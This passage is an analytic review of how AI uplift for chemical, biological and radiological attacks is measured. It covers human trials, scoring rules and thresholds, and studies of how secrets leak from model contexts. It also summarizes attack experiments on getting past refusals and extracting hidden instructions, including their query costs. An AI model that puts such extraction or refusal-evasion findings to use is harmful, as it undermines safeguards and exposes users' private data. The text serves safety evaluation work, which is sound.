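Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support that reading. They tested seven models on three tasks: getting past refusals, extracting hidden instructions, and recovering text that a model was supposed to have forgotten. When attackers adjusted their queries to earlier replies, the number of queries they needed was close to inversely proportional to the estimated information. Attackers who didn't adjust needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand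 queries. Also seeing the probabilities the model gave to its words cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

Query counts can enter a payoff calculation as a cost. If success is worth 1 and each query costs 0.002, a hundred queries cost 0.2 and a thousand cost 2, which is more than success is worth. If hiding the probabilities raises the number of queries needed from a hundred to a thousand, it would deter this attacker. But the experiments don't measure what success is worth. Kaneko and Baldwin count an attempt to get past refusals as successful if a safety classifier flags the reply as harmful, which doesn't show that the reply would help anyone do harm.

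### Secrets in a model's context

A model's *context* is the text available to it during a conversation, which can include private instructions, passwords or a user's calendar. Several 2026 papers show that a secret in the context can affect replies on unrelated subjects, even when the model refuses to reveal it.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models random numbers to protect, and trained a separate program to guess each number from the models' replies to ordinary requests. With Claude Opus 4.6, the program recovered every two-digit number in the test and 82% of the four-digit ones, which a blind guess would get right one time in 10,000. With eight-digit numbers, the program did best on Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovering 41% of individual digits. If successes on different digits were independent, an adversary who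 needs all eight would succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

These success rates are lower bounds on g-vulnerabilities, because a better program might guess more numbers correctly. With the four-digit leak, a thief with one free try would succeed with probability at least 0.82. Fairoze and colleagues also report the uncertainty left after the leak, calculated from the probabilities that the guessing program assigned. For the two-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, 2.06 of the original 6.64 bits remained. The program's best guesses were always right, but it was underconfident and gave the correct number a probability of only about a quarter. This makes no difference to a thief with a free try, but one who needs to be 80% sure and takes the program's probabilities at face value would usually not make an attempt.

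Telling a model to try harder to hide a secret doesn't reliably help. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to keep a word secret while writing about something else. When they were told to avoid anything associated with the word, readers trying to identify it from most of the models' texts did worse than chance, because the models steered away from it. A reader who allowed for this avoidance could partly recover the secret. Leakage theory would predict this, since it assumes an adversary who picks the best strategy and so learns from avoidance too.

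The same paper found no leakage from models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. But in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used a single list of random integers to tell which of four PINs an 8-billion-parameter model held, or whether it held none. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The results probably differ because their adversary had a copy of the model and could calculate how probable the list was under each candidate, while the other study's readers had only the text.

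Information-flow theory suits these experiments better than it suits hazardous public knowledge. The researchers choose the secret at random, so they know the prior. They can change the secret and run the model again, which lets them estimate every row of the channel table. No manual or website contains the secret number, so the public-knowledge objection doesn't apply and the baseline is a blind guess.

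A fact of chemistry, by contrast, has only one value. Researchers can't change it to see how the model's output would change, so they can observe only one row of the table, and the prior describes only somebody's ignorance. This affects the results of Glukhov and colleagues, whose proofs assume that the adversary's beliefs average out to the prior. A truthful model raises belief in the correct answer every time. If it always raises that belief from 0.1 to 0.9, their definition of average leakage gives 1.98 nats, while the formula they use in the proofs gives 0.14.

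The advantages for private contexts partly disappear outside the laboratory. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues inferred personal facts, such as health conditions, from routine replies. Their program detected 64% of the facts that were true and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were false. If one user in ten has a certain condition, a positive result raises the probability that a user has it from 10% to only 18%. As with the cancer test, the leak is worth nothing to someone who only wants to guess correctly, though an insurer might value it highly.

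### Uplift trials without gain functions

As of December 2026, no published uplift trial appears to have scored its results with a gain function. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a large laboratory trial, reports success rates and progress through the steps of each task. Gupta and colleagues compare experts' ratings with thresholds set for each type of weapon.

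Risk models come closer to measuring leakage, although they aren't trials. Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift as the expected probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. This ratio is the multiplicative leakage for an attacker whose gain is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Clymer and colleagues value outcomes by damage to the public rather than by the attacker's gain. Their estimates combine capability tests with expert judgement.

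The work on language models has developed largely apart from the theory of gain functions. Neither Glukhov and colleagues nor Kaneko and Baldwin cite the papers that introduced gain functions, although both build on Shannon's measure, which is a special case of gain-function leakage.

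## Human uplift trials: designs and results

The first randomized uplift trials to appear, both in 2024, had people write plans for biological attacks. RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were, according to Gupta and colleagues (P = 0.64, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 64% of the time if the model made no difference). OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students the internet either with or without GPT-4, and those with GPT-4 got slightly higher grades, by a margin that chance could explain. (Gupta and colleagues count OpenAI's study among those without a control group, but the participants without GPT-4 were one.)

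Later trials tested stronger models, and a few had people carry out a task instead of describing it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, about a third studied another technical subject, and the rest came from the humanities or elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had only the internet, on laptops and a network that blocked language models. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters did not affect the results.

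Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measuring RNA. Scientists who didn't know each participant's arm judged the results against standards set in advance. The main outcome, also set in advance, was success at all three middle tasks, because together they model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

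Four of the 77 participants with models achieved this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P-value for a benefit from the models was 0.759, so there was no sign of one on this measure. The results for single tasks were a little more favourable:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
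| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The model group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). Excluding people who stopped coming weakens random assignment's protection against bias, but the two arms lost almost equal numbers.

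The trial recorded only nine successes on the main outcome, too few to estimate the models' effect precisely. A standard calculation from these counts gives a range for the true difference from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the model group. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models raised the success rate from 7% to at least 20%. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

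The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The analysis gives a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that the AI models help at all. The number of extra successes depends heavily on how often novices succeed without the AI models. A ratio of 1.42 would mean about 3 more successes per hundred people on the three core tasks, but about 23 more on cell culture.

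The models' help was easier to see in partial progress than in completed tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. The exception was the last step of joining DNA. (Active Site's own summary reports 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are not independent. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so one early advantage can be counted many times. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

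The success rates also suggest that some novices were much better than others. If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher. This may be partly because participants had to meet certain conditions in earlier tasks before starting later ones, but it could also be because a few capable people did well at everything. If so, an average over all novices may be a poor guide to likely attackers, since people who attempt a difficult attack are probably self-selected partly for ability. The researchers checked whether the models helped some kinds of people more, such as those with more background in biology or more experience with AI, and found none. But they could run this check only on cell culture, where enough people succeeded.

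Between the second week and the eighth, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Wrong advice

Some readers took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out which explanation was right.

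Participants began with the DNA-joining task, the only one on which the model group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, they had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them. These choices depend on calculation, so a model should be able to help with them.

The original analysis may have understated how often people with models succeeded at the work by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which implied a success rate of 21% and made the work by hand look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who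 could have succeeded, so the success rate of the work by hand could be as high as 41%.

So about half of those who got this far did not know which combination works, and a better model could have supplied that fact. If better models had led all 60 people to the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who got the choice right may also have been better with their hands.

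The counts cover only the model group, so they also don't show that bad advice left people worse off than they would have been by themselves. But they fit the original paper's observation that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that people who used them submitted their first requests sooner but weren't noticeably more likely to get them right.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which matters because novices write many of them. The researchers conclude that future trials could find more uplift. That seems right, although even with better answers to the same questions, a novice still has to ask for the advice, follow it and notice when an experiment has gone wrong for a different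 reason.

### A three-day pilot

An earlier, much smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had a result in the same direction as the pooled estimate. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and asked each to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

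Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports a final total of three for the internet group, but its results for the two attempts add up to two.

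Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably helped both groups and makes the final totals harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of whether such trials are feasible, and its observations are more useful than its numbers. For example, in an earlier setup, volunteers talked to a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The version used in the trial mostly avoided this, but some participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

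They recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a trial can't find uplift if the control group already succeeds. Their own task was too easy by this standard. Active Site's core sequence met it, but hardly anyone in the model group could complete the sequence either, so the trial had almost no completions to compare. A task needs to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough that the model can help more people succeed, and researchers can't be sure where that range lies until they have run the trial.

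### Novices at a computer

Results are very different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

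Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. Each person could be compared with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds took on the programming tasks, and most did a single task, either with the models or without. The large effect is unlikely to be luck, but the results on the written questions rest on only ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good at using AI, as Zhang and colleagues mention that some participants had experience testing language models.

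The overall figure of 4.16 is probably not a plain average of the ratios on the eight tests, because the paper describes a roughly fourfold improvement on one test as its most extreme case. Like Active Site's ratio, the figure also doesn't show how often the control group succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the tests, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so some of this advantage may come from the extra time. Still, few people without training in a field could outscore its specialists by searching the internet for longer.

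More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than with a novice. The novices sometimes overruled a correct answer or asked for help in a way that didn't get the model's best answer. This reverses the usual picture, in which the person contributes judgement and the model contributes facts. The models' safeguards were apparently not the problem, since almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. In the decomposition used earlier, these novices had a large shortfall with the model, meaning that they fell well short of what its answers made possible, and an attacker who copied out those answers would have gained more than they did.

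Zhang and colleagues had participants write down their best guess and their confidence in it at regular intervals. Most trials lack this kind of data, which an analyst could use to estimate when people with different stakes would have been sure enough to act. But most participants on the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for accuracy, so they had little reason to report their confidence carefully.

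### Plans graded by experts

In a study that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had participants write complete plans, a task that falls between answering questions on a screen and working at a laboratory bench. It is by far the largest of these trials, with 527 participants by the paper's count (the group sizes it lists add up to 531). Each participant worked on an invented chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario, which described the attacker and limited the attacker's budget. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security graded every plan.

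The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if at least one grade improved by a tenth of its full range or more, and the improvement was statistically significant after a correction for the number of grades compared. The same grade had to pass both tests twice, once when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and once when they used it to revise a plan they had written without it.

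Only the radiological plans met this rule. In the chemical scenarios, revising with the model improved the operational side of the plans but not the technical side. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. Amazon had tested an unreleased version of its model. It then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer met the criteria.

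A rule this demanding produces few false alarms, but it can miss real help. A model that is excellent at starting a plan but useless at improving one would not meet it, even though an attacker only needs to start once. Gupta and colleagues found that these two kinds of uplift moved significantly in opposite directions in at least one area. "No material uplift" in the other three areas therefore means that the model didn't meet every part of the rule, and it could still have an effect that would matter to some attackers.

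The study also illustrates why a model's own ability is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. This may be because people could find more of what they needed for the chemical scenarios with a search engine, so equally good instructions added less, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

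Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions of what would happen. Such predictions can be wrong in the same direction for every plan. In the Active Site trial, most experts overestimated how much the models would help.

### Anthropic's trials with specialists

Anthropic has tested people who already have advanced training, because its upper threshold is about replacing rare expertise. It publishes the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models.

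In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
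| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But none of them produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable, and the actual average was well above that.

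The table also shows that these comparisons are rough. Opus 4.6 is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.5, yet the biologists who used it made more critical mistakes. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later groups had three. If an extra day can matter as much as a new model, a difference of one failure between groups of ten is weak evidence about the models. Mythos Preview also did about as well alone as with a person, which suggests that these biologists added very little to what it could do.

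In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists the model and asked for plans involving a hypothetical catastrophe. The card describes no control group, and graders judged how much the model had contributed. The graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model repeatedly elaborated on people's bad ideas without questioning them.

In June, Anthropic reported similar exercises for Mythos 5, its successor. Seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that the model gave significant uplift over the control group, but the card includes no scores for the trial, and a control group of three makes any comparison weak. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using AI, wrote biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift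 on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. Active Site's participants changed their minds about the models, so such self-reports deserve less weight than the grades.

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless task, protecting a crop against an invented disease. Six biologists each teamed up with an AI specialist and used Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a generalist outscored every team with a plant disease specialist, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the difference in expertise. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

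This result is less striking than it sounds because there were only six teams. If all of them had been equally good, generalist teams would still take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how wide the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. The only evidence on that question is the graders' estimate of the time saved, which is a judgement rather than a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

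Anthropic repeated the exercise in September for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the two exercises make it plausible that the model closes most of the gap between generalists and specialists on this task. The specialists' remaining advantage came mainly from noticing technical problems the model had not mentioned.

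The September card gives expert ratings but no results from a controlled trial. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Mythos Preview received the same median in April. Anthropic says it may leave out uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials are slow and unlikely to change its assessment.

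Anthropic's conclusions changed less over these months than its models did. It treats Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds and applies the corresponding safeguards, though it says it is hard to be sure. It judged that neither model had reached the upper threshold. For Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before, and added that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. So a model can stay below the upper threshold and still provide considerable uplift to the most capable attackers.

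### What a trial can estimate

Most of these trials appeared before anyone had written detailed rules for running them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in July 2026, borrows rules from medicine, psychology and other fields with a longer history of experiments. It organizes 33 guidelines around five questions about any trial. Does the score measure the ability people care about? Did the model cause the difference? Which other people, tasks and models does the result apply to? Is the statistical evidence strong enough? Can outsiders check what the researchers did?

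The guidance warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing without making anyone more capable. This is a bigger concern for graded plans than for laboratory work, because writing quality doesn't affect whether cells survive. A separate problem is whether a score matches what an attacker stands to gain.

Several of the trials provide weaker causal evidence than the word "trial" suggests. Anthropic compared groups that worked at different times under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues added a new model halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it, with no significant effect on the results. Active Site's evidence is stronger because it blocked the control group's access to language models. Only four people in that group reported occasionally using AI to study, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

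The third question is the hardest for AI research because the models keep changing. According to the guidance, a trial's result applies to one combination of people, task and model, and researchers need further evidence before extending it to others. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR, described such trials as too slow for the pace of the industry. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. This would work only if developers can tighten their safeguards after a release, so it would not help with models whose weights anyone can download.

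The guidance recommends a demanding standard for new causal claims, a P-value below 0.005. The study by Zhang and colleagues easily meets it, but Active Site's best single result, a P-value of 0.025 for cell culture among regular attenders, does not. Romero-Severson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that researchers should give up on formal tests and concentrate on describing in detail where people succeed and fail, because people differ so much and uplift is so hard to measure.

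The arithmetic gives them some support. If the true effect on Active Site's core tasks were the estimated ratio of 1.42, raising the success rate from about 7% to 9%, a trial would need roughly 1,200 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. That is about sixteen times as many people in total as took part. But description alone would not tell a developer how large the uplift is. To calculate payoffs, a developer most needs an estimate with an interval that reflects its uncertainty, which neither a significance test nor a set of observations can replace. The developer can use an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 directly in the calculation, but may enter zero uplift if the trial reports only "no significant difference".

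### From the screen to the bench

Zhang and colleagues found that models multiplied novices' accuracy by about 4 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), while the pooled laboratory estimate is only 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). The intervals barely miss overlapping. Better models can't explain the gap, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The difference is too large to ignore, although the comparison is loose because the first figure measures correct answers and the second measures completed tasks.

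Part of the explanation must be that hands-on skill limits what advice can achieve. Even on the most generous count, more than half of the people in the DNA task who made the right choices still failed. But on the same count, about as many people failed because of a wrong choice as made the right choices, and making those choices was the kind of problem that models were supposed to be good at.

Another reason may be that the writer of a test question already knows what is important. The question contains the necessary details and leaves out most of the distractions, so a novice can pass it to a model almost unchanged. In a laboratory, novices have to work out for themselves what to ask and what the model needs to know. Consistent with this, mid-2025 models did much worse with poor questions. In the Active Site trial, about 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture, although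 a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong.

If this is right, some of the gap will close without any improvement in people's manual skills, as models get better at asking for missing details and people get used to working with them. The METR article similarly argues that trials may underestimate what a model can do in the world because participants have had little time to learn how to use it. An attacker with a year to prepare would have more time to learn than trial participants do.

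The laboratory trials tested novices, and Anthropic's specialists worked on paper, so none of these trials had trained scientists do laboratory work with and without a model. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. For now, estimates of how much a model adds to what a skilled team can physically do have to come from graded plans and experts' opinions.

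## What trial scores assume about the adversary's gains

Anyone who scores a trial has to decide how much each result is worth. Active Site's main outcome gave people who finished two of the three core tasks the same score as people who finished none. A points rubric would have given two finished tasks about two thirds of the marks. Both rules are gain functions, because they assign a number to every action in every state of the world. But researchers usually choose a score because they can measure it reliably, and they seldom say what kind of attacker would have those gains.

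### Who would want to maximize each score

One way to find the gain function behind a score is to describe someone who would be content to maximize it:

| Score | Someone whose payoff it matches |
|---|---|
| Whole workflow completed | Needs every part and gains nothing from partial progress |
| Successes on single tasks | Can sell each finished task separately at the same price |
| Rubric points | Earns a fee per point, so good work in one part makes up for a fatal flaw in another |
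| Accuracy on questions | Has to answer questions drawn at random from the test |
| Count of critical errors | Pays a specialist the same fee to fix each error |
| Experts' estimates of success | Gains 1 if the plan works and 0 if it fails, provided that the experts are right |

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants lost nothing by failing. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, and the main analysis counted people who dropped out as not having completed it. Someone who saw early on that an attempt was hopeless and gave up therefore got the same score as someone who kept failing for eight weeks, although the difference would matter to a real attacker.

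Rubric scores can mislead when a plan needs all of its parts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The rubric listed 14 things a plan should contain to work in a laboratory. If a plan needs all 14, one with 13 is no more useful than one with 3 to someone who must follow it as written. The difference between the models was not significant, and there was one large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a comparison between two models can't show this by itself, since both might add a lot to an internet search. If the outlier was an unusually good plan, it may have been the only useful one.

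Counts of critical errors have a similar problem, because the value of a lower count depends on the user's skill at finding and fixing errors, which the count doesn't measure. Any one critical failure would ruin the procedure in Anthropic's protocol trial, so someone who follows a protocol exactly gains nothing from a drop in the average from 6.6 failures to 4.3. The drop helps only someone who can correct errors. If each error has an independent 50% chance of being caught and fixed, a protocol with six errors works 1.6% of the time and one with four works 6.3% of the time. If the chance is 80%, the figures are 26% and 41%.

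An accuracy score can also hide the fact that partly correct answers earned no credit. On several of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, each question listed up to ten statements, and a participant had to pick out exactly the true ones. The researchers also scored answers with partial credit, based on how many changes would make an answer correct. Novices with models did better under both scoring rules, so the conclusion here doesn't depend on which rule is used.

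Experts' estimates come closest to an expected payoff because they are already probabilities. Gupta and colleagues told their experts to rate each step of a plan as if all the earlier steps had succeeded. An analyst can therefore multiply the ratings for a plan and compare the product with the experts' direct estimate for the whole plan. For example, if five steps are each rated at 60%, the plan has about an 8% chance of success.

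But experts can be badly calibrated. In the Amazon study, the technical experts gave chemical plans written with the model an average chance of about 11% of delivering the weapon, and also about 11% of causing mass casualties. This implies that almost every delivered weapon would cause mass casualties. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues cite, 214 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, and only 11 of those caused 100 or more casualties. The invented scenarios differ from the historical plots, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

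### Three payoffs for one trial

Active Site's results look different depending on which adversary one has in mind. Suppose that one needs all three core tasks, another gains equally from each core task, and another gains a little from every further step:

| Payoff | With models | Internet only | Estimated effect of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for completing all three core tasks | 0.052 | 0.066 | −0.014 (−0.099 to 0.069) |
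| 1 for each core task completed | 1.03 | 0.86 | +0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) |
| Rises with the furthest step reached | | | Positive on all four tasks with recorded steps (probability 81% to 96%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The interval for single tasks is calculated as if success on one core task were unrelated to success on the others. It should be wider, because people who manage one task are probably more likely to manage another.

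The estimated effect is negative for an adversary who needs the whole workflow and positive for the other two. Chance could easily explain the negative sign, since two more complete workflows in the model group would have reversed it. The raw ratio for the whole workflow is 0.79, but Active Site's pooled statistical model, which also uses the results on single tasks, gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The data are too sparse to show whether the models hurt or helped an adversary who needs the whole workflow. An analyst who reports only the raw estimate will still report harm or help depending on what counts as a success.

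The sign can even change within one task. In the DNA-joining task, 22 people with models and 18 without reached the intermediate milestone of one nearly correct product, but 12 with models and 14 without finished, which required two perfect products. If finishing adds more than about 1.7 times what the milestone alone is worth, these results favour the internet group. In virus production, by contrast, more people with models met the final standard (14, against 9 without), though ten in each arm reached the milestone. People could meet the final standard without reaching the milestone because the two measured different things. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

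An all-or-nothing payoff depends on exactly where the threshold for success is set. After the trial ended, but before the analysis team knew which arm each participant had been in, the researchers cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. The correction was sensible, but it did not change how much virus an attacker would need.

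### Chains and bottlenecks

Suppose a thief has to get through five doors in a row, and his chances at each door are independent of the others. Help from a model raises his chance at each door from 0.5 to 0.7, so the average score per door rises by a factor of 1.4. His chance of getting through all five rises from 0.5⁵ = 0.031 to 0.7⁵ = 0.168, a factor of 5.4. A grader who averages the doors would therefore report a much smaller relative improvement than the thief gets.

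Averages can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose the thief has a 0.95 chance at each of four easy doors and a 0.02 chance at the fifth, hard door. The chance of getting through all five is 0.95⁴ × 0.02 = 0.016. A model that makes the four easy doors certain raises this to 0.020, a gain of less than half a percentage point, while the average score rises from 0.764 to 0.804. A model that instead raises the chance at the hard door to 0.22 produces the same average score, but it raises the thief's chance of getting through all five to 0.179, a gain more than forty times as large.

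These calculations assume that success at one step is independent of success at the others. If half of all thieves can open every door and the rest can open none, the chance of opening any one door is 0.5, and so is the chance of opening all five. Raising the share of capable thieves to 0.7 then multiplies the chance of opening all five by only 1.4. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. In Active Site's trial, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks would favour the model group, although slightly more people in the internet group completed all three. An analyst therefore needs to know which people succeeded at which steps, as well as the success rate for each step.

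### What thresholds miss

Developers have to turn such results into decisions. METR's article on the Active Site trial urges companies to think in advance about which results should trigger safeguards, and notes that future trials might find a larger effect, for example a rise of 15 percentage points. Other reports use ratios. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the key steps. Anthropic uses the internet as the comparison in such trials because it is the most accessible alternative to a model. Gupta and colleagues list the resulting ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

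Suppose an adversary values success at 1, failure at −1 and not trying at 0, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to succeed. One rule flags any model that at least doubles the chance of success, and another flags any model that raises it by at least 10 percentage points.

| Chance of success | Doubling rule | Ten-point rule | Payoff uplift | Payoff uplift if failure is free |
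|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Flags | Doesn't flag | 0 | 0.009 |
| 5% to 30% | Flags | Flags | 0 | 0.25 |
| 48% to 56% | Doesn't flag | Doesn't flag | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 60% to 75% | Doesn't flag | Flags | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Both rules flag the rise from 5% to 30%, which would not persuade this adversary to try, and miss the rise from 48% to 56%, which would. The ten-point rule does better if the adversary loses nothing by failing, because payoff uplift then equals the difference in success rates. But it would still miss a small rise in the chance of something extremely valuable to the adversary.

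In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ratios and differences ranked two results differently. Access to models raised the average score on a virology test from 0.051 to 0.277, a ratio of 5.4. On one programming task it raised the score from 0.167 to 0.778, a smaller ratio of 4.7 but a difference almost three times as large. A rule that flagged fivefold improvements would flag the virology test but not the programming task. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4.

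For rubric scores, a ratio also depends on how many points a useless plan gets. If a control group averages 20 points and a group using a model averages 50.6, the ratio is 2.53. If the graders also gave every plan 20 points for being legible, the ratio would fall to 1.77, even though no one's ability to carry out a plan would have changed.

Amazon's rule uses an absolute margin instead of a ratio. Besides statistical significance, it requires a grade to improve by a tenth of its range, both in plans started with the model and in plans revised with it. For the experts' estimates of success, this is ten percentage points, which is too wide a margin for rare events. The technical experts gave biological plans written with the model an average chance of 7% of delivering the weapon and about 2.6% of causing mass casualties. Neither estimate could have met that margin even if the control plans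 had scored zero. A model could still pass on another grade, such as the accuracy of a single step, but a large improvement in one step may barely raise the chance of overall success. For the thief with the hard door, raising the chance at one of the easy doors from 0.85 to 0.95 would meet the ten-point margin but add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of getting through all five.

The significance test introduces another payoff. Gupta and colleagues used rank tests, which for separate groups measure roughly how often a plan written with the model beats one written without it. That frequency matters to someone in a contest. But if a model gives one person in twenty a plan that works and leaves everyone else where they were, the rank test will barely detect the change, even though the average chance of success rises by about five percentage points.

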